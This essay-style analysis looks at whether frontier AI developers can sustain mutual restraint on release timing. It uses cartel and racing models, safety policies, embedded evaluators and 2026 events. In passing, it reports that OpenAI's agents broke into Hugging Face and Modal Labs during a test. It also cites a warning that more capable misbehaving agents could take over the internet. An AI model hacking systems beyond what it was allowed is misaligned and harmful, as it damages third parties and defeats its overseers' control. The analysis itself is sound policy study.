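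A better model alone gives its developer only a short lead. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the gap between the best and tenth-best models on Chatbot Arena had halved in a year, to 5.4 percent, and that the top two were 0.7 percent apart. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. GPT-4 had stayed ahead for most of a year, but Claude 3 led the rankings for a couple of weeks.

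Bing is an especially useful comparison because Microsoft put GPT-4 into it in February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI offered the model under its own name. Microsoft had the better model, charged nothing for it and already had hundreds of millions of customers. But Bing's share of web searches stayed below 4 percent, and most people who wanted a chatbot kept using ChatGPT.

A developer therefore seems to gain a great deal from being first with a new kind of product, but little from being first with a better version of an existing one. ChatGPT was a new kind of product, and so were the tools that let a model write and run code by itself, which brought Anthropic much of its business revenue in 2025. Most frontier releases are better versions of existing products, so a developer that holds one back for a month or two probably loses less than its managers fear, unless the model can do something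 customers have never been able to buy.

However, managers act on their fears. Anthropic told investors in 2023 that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch, OpenAI twice hurried in response to a rival's launch, and Google lowered its standards for risk within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Developers who believe that T is 5 will act accordingly, even if the customers they would win are worth much less. Restraint could become easier if they learned that T is lower, and Altman's remark about Gemini 3 suggests that they sometimes do.

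### Restraint that leaves no trace

These episodes are a biased sample. Journalists write about launches and the rush that follows, but they rarely write about a model held back for an extra three months because its rivals are also waiting. Suppose companies practised restraint 20 times, and it held 12 times and failed 8 times. If outsiders learned of every failure but only 2 of the successes, they would see 8 failures in 10 cases and conclude that restraint fails 80 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

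GPT-2 offers rare evidence about the missing cases because OpenAI made inquiries. More than five groups had replicated the model by August 2019, but none had published a full-sized version. Without OpenAI's report, people would remember little besides the students' release. Even so, Solaiman and colleagues could not find out what had become of most of the copies. The seven months GPT-4 spent unreleased are on record only because OpenAI chose to disclose when training had ended.

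Focusing on the famous episodes also creates a bias in the other direction. Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and that September Character.AI was opened by two former Google engineers who had left after failing to persuade the company to release their chatbot. Both came before ChatGPT, and neither prompted Google or Anthropic to release anything. People remember ChatGPT as the launch that started the race because, unlike those two, it drew a hundred million users in two months. Developers appear to tolerate a rival's release until it starts to win customers, which would make their thresholds higher than the famous episodes suggest.

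In the table, days run from the first mover's release.

| Episode | First mover | Days until others followed | What the first mover kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2, 2019** | Two students with a copy | 75 (OpenAI, on its existing plan) | Academic credit |
| **Image generators, 2022** | Midjourney, then Stability AI | From Stability AI's release: 37 (OpenAI), 72 (Google, limited) | A profitable business for Midjourney, little for Stability AI |
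| **ChatGPT, 2022** | OpenAI | 104 (Anthropic), 111 (Google) | Most consumer use, but a shrinking share of business |
| **Claude 3, 2024** | Anthropic | 70 (OpenAI, no known link) | About two weeks at the top of a leaderboard |
| **R1, 2025** | DeepSeek | 11 (OpenAI, already planned) | A brief lead in app downloads |
| **November 2025** | OpenAI | 5 (xAI), 6 (Google), 12 (Anthropic) | Nothing clear |
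| **"Code red", 2025** | Google, with Gemini 3 | 23 (OpenAI) | A growing share of consumer use |

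## Whether rivals can detect and answer a breach

Rivals can detect a breach of an understanding about release dates within hours, because a launch is public. OpenAI could answer Gemini 3 within 23 days because Google had launched it publicly. But a developer that is keeping to the understanding can't easily prove it. OpenAI kept the finished GPT-4 in-house for seven months, and for most of that time rivals had no reliable way to tell whether OpenAI was holding the model back, still building it or failing to make it work.

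A developer that is deliberately waiting and one that is late both release nothing, so rivals cannot tell from the lack of a release whether a developer is holding back. A waiting developer will continue to wait as long as its rivals do, while a late one will release as soon as its model works. Two companies can therefore appear to practise mutual restraint for six months when only one of them is holding back. When the late company launches its model, the other sees a betrayal, even though the late company did not know of any understanding between them.

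The same ambiguity weakens the threat of punishment. A company considering an early release wants to know whether its rivals have comparable models ready, because releasing early is more tempting if they would be slow to respond. A developer with no model in reserve gains by letting rivals think it has one, so a developer that does have a strong model in reserve has trouble showing that it isn't bluffing.

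### Breakdown without a breach

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled a cartel in which each firm decides how much to sell but can't see how much the others sell. It sees only the market price, which falls when a rival secretly sells too much, but also when customers happen to want less. Firms can't tell which of these caused a drop, so they settle on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all sell at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then go back to restricting sales.

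The threat of a price war keeps firms from cheating, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms can infer that weak demand caused the low prices, because cheating would not have been profitable. They have to fight the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, any firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

Suppose two AI developers are each holding back a model with strong hacking skills. One of them upgrades the model it already sells, making it better at finding software flaws, and over the next month some of the other developer's customers leave. The first developer may have only fixed some bugs and cut its price. Or it may have trained the upgrade on answers from the model it was holding back, which would bring some of that model's abilities to market under an old name. The second developer can see the test scores and its own lost sales, but not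 the training records. If it decides that the upgrade was a breach, it releases its own model, ending the mutual restraint even if the first developer hadn't violated it.

Let d be the chance that a real breach sets off retaliation, and ε the chance that a generation without any breach does. With the earlier payoffs (R = 4, T = 5 and P = 2) and a permanent return to racing, the condition for restraint is

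δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d − 3ε)

The table gives the smallest δ that sustains restraint.

| Chance that rivals notice a real breach (d) | No false alarms | False alarm in 10% of generations | False alarm in 20% of generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| **50%** | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| **30%** | 0.63 | 0.77 | Impossible |

The top row fits the open release of a new model, which nobody could miss. The lower rows fit an upgrade that quietly draws on a withheld model. A one-percentage-point rise in false alarms does more damage than the same rise in missed breaches. Both make honest waiting harder to distinguish from cheating, but false alarms also make it less rewarding.

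False alarms also affect how long a punishment should last. A developer with a δ of 0.9 values endless restraint at 40 and endless racing at 20. If one generation in ten has a false alarm and the punishment is permanent, restraint lasts ten generations on average and is worth 30.5. If both sides race for a single generation and then return to restraint, restraint is worth 38.3, and the threat still deters any breach that rivals are sure to notice.

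People may not resume cooperation after a suspected breach. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, an experiment that tested Green and Porter's theory alongside Rotemberg and Saloner's, found some support for both, but permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. If AI companies reacted the same way, a single upgrade mistaken for a breach could end restraint permanently. The ability to monitor one another helped participants collude, but information about demand did not, and in some cases it may have reduced cooperation.

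### When knowing more increases the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can beat a more capable one by choosing a lower safety level. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

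If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would expect about s − Δ from winning, against (1 − e)s from letting the leader win. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

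Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows even its own. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **1** | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
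| **1** | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a company with a finished model knows something about its own. The useful comparison is therefore between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Publishing capabilities usually makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so the race is dangerous only when every team is weak. Once capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, even if both are strong. Between milder rivals, publication can make the race safer if skill matters little compared with cutting corners.

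The model has only one round, so no team can respond to what it learns by punishing a rival later. Information about rivals can reveal only how close they are. In Green and Porter's cartel model, by contrast, firms lack information about each other's conduct, and better information would prevent needless price wars. Transparency should therefore help sustain restraint when it shows companies whether the others kept to a rule, but intensify the race when it shows them how narrow the gap is.

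An inspector could confirm that a company stayed below a limit on training without revealing how good its model was. This is much harder for release dates, because a developer can prove that it is delaying a release only by proving that it has a model to release, which shows its rivals how close it is. The harm from this disclosure may be small among the leading American companies, which already know from their public models that they are close to one another. It would be greater for a company that everyone had assumed was a year behind.

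OpenAI has begun publishing how its models' perplexity has changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company proposed using perplexity, with other tests, to judge when a developer has reached a shared safety threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means that the model is about as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If every developer published honest scores, each could see whether the others were improving faster than agreed. The same scores would also show each developer exactly how far ahead or behind it was, but not whether a rival's model was ready to release.

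### Safety policies as published trigger strategies

A company can reduce the confusion by publishing how it will react to its rivals. A clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system with a High or Critical level of dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out.

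OpenAI's policy is a mild trigger strategy. It allows OpenAI to respond to a breach but doesn't commit it to doing so, and it concerns safeguards rather than release dates, though weaker requirements would let OpenAI release sooner. It probably deters very little, because a reckless developer would only face a rival that had become somewhat faster but was still more careful than itself.

The clause does more to show everyone that a single reckless release could loosen the rules. Suppose three companies with this clause keep their safeguards at a strength of 10, and a fourth releases a model with safeguards of 4. Each of the three could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the fourth. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but it becomes easier to satisfy after a bad release, because attackers who already have one unguarded model gain less from another. An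 open-weight developer that never promised anything could trigger the loosening. The clause also sets no date or condition for restoring the stricter safeguards, whereas Green and Porter's rule includes a return to cooperation.

OpenAI still cited this framework on 1 September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for hacking in *Path to Astra*. By then the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The article put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent, a rough indication of how much computing a company could save by matching a less careful rival.

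In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote let it relax those safeguards only if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a more flexible policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

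Anthropic explained its reasoning in the new policy, whose latest revision is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought it more honest to abandon them openly than to break them quietly.

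Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected others to race ahead while it paused, though it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Qi treats the withdrawal as direct confirmation that commitments fail under competitive pressure, but here the fear of being overtaken was enough, without a rival breaking any understanding. Anthropic kept the freedom to wait, and used it within weeks when it limited access to Mythos Preview.

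It also made new commitments that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. They don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it is good at hacking.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival could end it by getting close, without releasing anything. Armstrong and colleagues' warning applies directly here, because news of a rival's progress would remove a reason to wait.

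Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong safety case. If a competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly copy, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Under its clause, OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has behaved badly. Anthropic's commitments reverse that burden of proof, since it must match careful rivals only if it has strong evidence of their care. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

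Whether companies wait by default or only with proof that a rival is careful matters a great deal when they know little about each other. Suppose two careful companies each have a 40 percent chance of confirming that the other is careful, and a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is reckless. If their judgments are independent, both wait 90 percent of the time when the rule is to wait unless they see recklessness, but only 16 percent of the time when the rule requires proof of care. The second rule doesn't oblige either company to hold back first, so if every company copied Anthropic's rule, they could all remain in a race they wanted to leave.

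Google DeepMind's position in 2025 was closer to Anthropic's new one. In the February version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company described its mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Rivals could learn from this that Google's caution was conditional, but the company did not specify what a rival would have to do to change it or how Google would respond.

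Anthropic makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If the company justifies going ahead with a risky model largely by pointing to the risks that others already impose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve the report making that case. The report must also compare Anthropic's capabilities and precautions with those of its rivals. OpenAI must announce any change in its safeguards, which gives an accused rival a chance to dispute the charge. Such procedures won't deter a determined defector, but they could prevent a race from starting over an upgrade that rivals mistake for a breach.

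### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider with access to a company's records could settle many of these doubts. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, because they could check training methods and safety practices as well as finished models. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

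OpenAI followed in November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded assessors, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a report that a lab had broken an understanding about release timing useless, even if the same delay would do no harm to a study of a model's honesty.

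The White House Accord extends outside checks to companies that might not have invited them. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six signatories had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before it is clear what the auditors must check.

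| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | What the company may withhold | What competitors learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Much of what an employee can | Narrow redactions, but no veto | What METR publishes, once it has finished |
| **Four assessors at OpenAI** | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Confidential details, and OpenAI may request a delay | What the assessors publish, possibly later |
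| **Auditors under the Accord** | Depends on standards due in January 2027 | Not yet settled | Probably nothing before 2027 |

Evaluators could help most in cases that rivals can't judge from outside. An evaluator with access to training records could establish whether an upgrade drew on a withheld model, which would reduce both missed breaches and false alarms. It could also tell whether a company is deliberately waiting or is running late. But evaluators' role is to assess safety, and none of the announced terms require them to certify that a company is holding back a finished model because its rivals are doing the same.

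Their reports may also arrive too late. OpenAI disclosed a hacking incident in July, and METR published its investigation on 26 August. Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly. It can leave other internal models out of its reports altogether. When outside reviewers examine one of the company's regular risk reports, they receive it within a week after the board does and then have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come up to 37 days after the board receives the report. By comparison, four companies released frontier models within twelve days in November 2025.

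A report that takes a month or more can still deter secret breaches if companies expect to compete for years, but it can't reassure a rival that has just seen a suspicious upgrade and has its own model ready. To reassure that rival, an evaluator would need to answer a narrow question within days, such as whether the upgrade used the withheld model, and publish only a yes or no, which would reveal little about how close the companies were.

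METR is in an unusual position to provide such answers because it already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both were holding back finished models, METR's staff might be the only outsiders who knew, and either company would find it easier to wait if it knew the other was waiting. But METR could hardly tell either company in private, because that would disclose the other's confidential plans, and a court might see the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

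## Whether developers held back releases in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced several of their own release delays in 2026, so outsiders did not have to rely only on evaluators to learn about withheld models. These announcements help show whether the fear that executives expressed changed what their companies did. A company's stated reason for a delay is weaker evidence than what its rivals had already released, what the company gave up by waiting, and what it did when the delay ended.

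| Date | Step | What it restrained | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7 April** | Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies | Release | Announced |
| **9 April** | Axios reports that OpenAI is preparing a similarly limited product | Release | Possibly tacit |
| **9 June** | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use | Nothing | None |
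| **July** | OpenAI pauses some training and internal use after its agents hack Hugging Face | Training, internal use | Announced |
| **7 August** | OpenAI postpones Astra and suspends some internal work with it | Release, internal use | Announced |
| **18 August** | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and a hold on its largest run | Training | Announced |
| **3 September** | OpenAI releases Astra as GPT-6 Astra | Nothing | None |
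| **12 September** | Leaders of four companies endorse slower development | Nothing specific | Announced |
| **15 September** | OpenAI confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Direct contact |
| **29 September** | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Nothing on timing | Agreed |
| **September to November** | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new frontier models | Nothing | None |
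| **30 November** | Anthropic says it has delayed its next model, postponed launches and will limit how it uses new models | Release, training, internal use | Announced |

Only OpenAI's limited product in April is a plausible case of tacit restraint. In most other cases, a company announced its own decision and gave reasons unrelated to its rivals.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said the model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws. Axios reported that some of the flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Amodei wrote in June that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

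Anthropic announced the model but kept it from the public. In 2022 it had kept its first chatbot secret, and OpenAI reportedly hurried ChatGPT out because of rumours about it. A company that announces a restriction tells its rivals that it has a strong model, which may alarm them, but also that it doesn't plan to sell the model widely yet, which should calm them.

OpenAI seems to have responded by restricting its own security product. It must have started work on the product before Anthropic's announcement, because a company can't build one in two days. Mythos could only have affected how widely OpenAI offered it.

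Anthropic could also wait without much competitive risk. Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. If Anthropic's rivals were on the trend, none of them could soon have offered the same capability to the customers it was turning away.

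The general public waited 63 days, until Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Those nine weeks were shorter than both head starts that *The Oracle's Gambit* calculated for defenders, 12 weeks with one software flaw and 24 with two. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because defenders kept part of their advantage for as long as the safeguards held.

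The release of Fable 5 doesn't appear to have made OpenAI hurry. Two months later, OpenAI was holding Astra back and cited only its own test results and safety rules as reasons.

### The breach and the petition

In early June, OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed publicly about slowing down. OpenAI argued in a report on 3 June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules. A day later, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios called Anthropic the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

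OpenAI's position shifted after 21 July, when it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The petition for an international framework followed within days. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's Pachocki signed it, and that both companies endorsed it within hours.

In an assurance game, each developer needs to know that the others would prefer to wait. The petition gave Anthropic and OpenAI public evidence that each other's leaders would. But its signatories asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary, and signing did not commit anyone to delay anything in the meantime, including the release of new models.

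Both companies soon paused some training, and some people in the industry credited the petition. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". However, OpenAI wrote that immediately after the breach, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The breach also helped prompt the petition, which therefore came too late to explain OpenAI's first pause, though it may have made later ones easier to defend inside the company.

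Amodei wrote in September that incidents similar to OpenAI's breach, but less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's breach had happened to it. A public scare like this could make several developers cautious at once, and so make each more confident that the others would wait.

### OpenAI's August slowdown

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

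The next day, OpenAI announced the finding, delayed Astra's release, slowed its development and suspended internal work that did not meet the new security rules. When the company disclosed its training pause on 18 August, it said those rules had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many Astra workloads were still on hold.

The limits on internal use are the best evidence that OpenAI was worried. A company that held back a finished model for commercial reasons would still have good reason to let its own researchers use it. OpenAI restricted internal use even though that use would have helped the company most in the race and customers would never have seen it.

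The delay in the release is weaker evidence. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning and two days after it had confirmed the Critical rating. It was also short of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that a week after the launch, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan so that it could keep serving existing ones. If OpenAI could not have served many more customers in August, it gave up little by waiting.

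OpenAI's August delay doesn't look tacit either. Anthropic already had a Mythos-class model on general sale, so OpenAI was not relying on an understanding that such models would stay private. Astra may have been more capable than Fable 5, in which case OpenAI could still have hoped that nobody would release a model as strong as Astra. Neither of its August statements mentions this hope.

### The lull in August

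On 19 August, the day after OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Siegler wrote about the leading developers, "we're sort of paused?" He noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had each held models back or were doing so, and suggested that recent incidents had made developers nervous about pushing further.

Google also had a gap in releases, but only for its largest models. It had updated Flash, its faster and cheaper line, roughly every three weeks, and it released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. It had still not released the more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Pro疑似泄露，“AI减速”又成空话* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that dismisses the slowdown as empty talk.

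Google's absence among the largest models adds almost nothing to the evidence for tacit restraint, although someone who looked only at those models could have concluded that three rivals were waiting for one another. Siegler offered a simpler explanation, that Google had fallen behind again. Huxiu reported speculation that Google had skipped 3.5 Pro to concentrate on Gemini 4.

OpenAI released Astra, a model it rated Critical, on 3 September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that the company described Astra as a "generational leap". On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an even more powerful model, which it had not released, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

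### The statements of 12 September

The pressure for a public commitment grew that week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of the warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to the argument about reputation with recruits, a company will become more cautious when caution helps it keep people like Coxon.

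Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, 12 September. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable might take over the internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay an hour later. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

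Within nine hours, the leaders of four rival developers publicly told one another that they wanted to go more slowly. Short of an agreement, this is probably the best way to create common knowledge of a shared preference, but the leaders gave up nothing by making the statements.

Altman also gave a more expensive signal in an interview released the same day. He said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A company that postpones a large share sale gives up money, or at least waits for it. The signal is still ambiguous, because stock investors were nervous that autumn and OpenAI may have had financial reasons to wait.

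The replies were probably less spontaneous than they looked. According to Siddiqui, who cited Bloomberg, Altman had told employees earlier that week that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with rivals, though some rivals might refuse. Three days after the essay, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

That confirmation means the September statements were not tacit restraint, which requires that rivals not communicate directly. It also casts doubt on whether the August lull was tacit. Three to five weeks before 15 September was 11 to 25 August, so the companies may already have been talking while Siegler was wondering why everyone had paused. They have not disclosed whether they discussed release dates, and the subscribers' lawsuit may depend on whether they did. If they discussed only safety tests, each could still have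 been guessing when the others would launch.

### Releases after the statements

A week after the statements, Huxiu reported signs that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were testing their next models. Much of this came from users' screenshots and a chart of test scores that Huxiu doubted, so it proved little at the time. The companies' later releases are better evidence.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies that had been working together on safety, all released new frontier models within eleven weeks of endorsing a slower pace. Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, its safety report on a new model, in September. Google had released Gemini 4 by late October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one version first. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI announced two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* the same month.

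Amodei had anticipated the charge of hypocrisy. He wrote in the September essay that pacing means companies should take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training or technical progress. "Progress will still seem fast," he added. In November he went further and called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits.

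By that definition, the autumn releases didn't break the promise. But the definition makes the promise very hard to test. Nobody announced how fast the companies would otherwise have gone, so an outsider can't tell whether Fable 5.2 arrived in November because Anthropic had slowed down or because that was when it was ready. A rival couldn't tell either, so it couldn't use the promise to decide whether to keep waiting.

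Altman offered a stricter standard in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), saying that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible case that it was safe. Because this standard makes no reference to competitors, a company that followed it would delay release until it had such a case, regardless of what rivals did. OpenAI still judges its own case, though the assessors it named in November can now examine parts of it.

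### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced its broadest slowdown of the year. Press reports described it differently. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) mentioned delays to training and some product launches.

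In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

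A company that postpones pretraining has no finished model to hold back. Rivals might not notice the effect for months, until an expected launch doesn't happen. Postponing the products is closer to restraint on release, but Anthropic hasn't made its decision depend on anyone else's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its own safety progress by January.

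Besides the six-week delay, Anthropic shifted staff to safety and security work. It had moved dozens of technical staff over the preceding months, mostly from teams that build and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These transfers will slow its research for longer than the delay, and they would be awkward to reverse if the announcement were only for show.

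Anthropic also agreed to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve others. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a company produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait adds at most about 8 percent to the cycle, while 60 to 90 days could add between a third and a half. Anthropic's trial is therefore much weaker than the rule it recommends for everyone, as expected of a company that cannot count on its rivals to do the same.

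Patel's proposal to limit internal use required a developer to release the model publicly first. Amodei's waiting period starts without a release, so it would not push a company to launch a model it considers dangerous. It also would not reveal the model's existence to competitors, unless the company or its evaluators reported that the wait had started.

The timing made it easier for Anthropic to delay. Its newest product, Fable 5.2, was only three weeks old. The company had also just sold shares to the public, and the earlier analysis of booms suggests that a company is most tempted to release before a listing and better able to wait afterwards. Anthropic's actions fit that pattern, since it released a model, listed its shares, and then announced the delay. But the training delay itself began in November, and Anthropic may have decided on it before the listing.

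The company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is a poor measure of a delay's financial cost, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the belief that investors will not tolerate a slower developer. If investors see caution as a sign of a well-run company, waiting helps a developer's reputation, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

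Also on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The same day, Google DeepMind's Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. In their account of the day, Anthropic was the only company to report a delay of its own.

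### How the record fits the four views

If the developers had been following a trigger strategy, they would have waited together until one of them released. In 2026 they mostly waited at different times. Anthropic restricted Mythos from April to June, OpenAI held back Astra in August, and Anthropic slowed down again in November. The releases that followed Astra's launch in the autumn could have been retaliation, but each company was due to release something, and no comparable rush had followed Fable 5's launch in June. August is the only month when the waits may have overlapped, and by then the companies may have been in direct contact. There is therefore little evidence that repeated competition sustained restraint, although successful restraint of that kind would leave few traces.

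Fear of harm changed what the companies did. OpenAI's pauses closely followed a breach and an alarming test result, and they restricted work that nobody outside the company could have seen. But fear affected training and internal use more than release dates, probably because the danger now arose before release. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it worried about what the public would do with it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so holding back a release would not have stopped them.

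This also complicates the prediction that restraint becomes easier once every developer knows that the others are afraid. The statements of 12 September should have raised each company's confidence in its rivals, yet the companies kept releasing new models. They may still have doubted one another, or they may have thought the new models were safe enough to sell and seen no reason to hold them back.

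Pessimists can point to the short waits. Anthropic restricted Mythos-class models for nine weeks, and OpenAI postponed Astra for less than four. Both companies stopped waiting well before any law or shared standard was in place. However, no developer is known to have rushed out a model to exploit either wait. If being first gave a strong advantage, April and August should have been good times to release a model ahead of a cautious rival. Instead, OpenAI prepared a limited product in April, and Google released only another small model in August.

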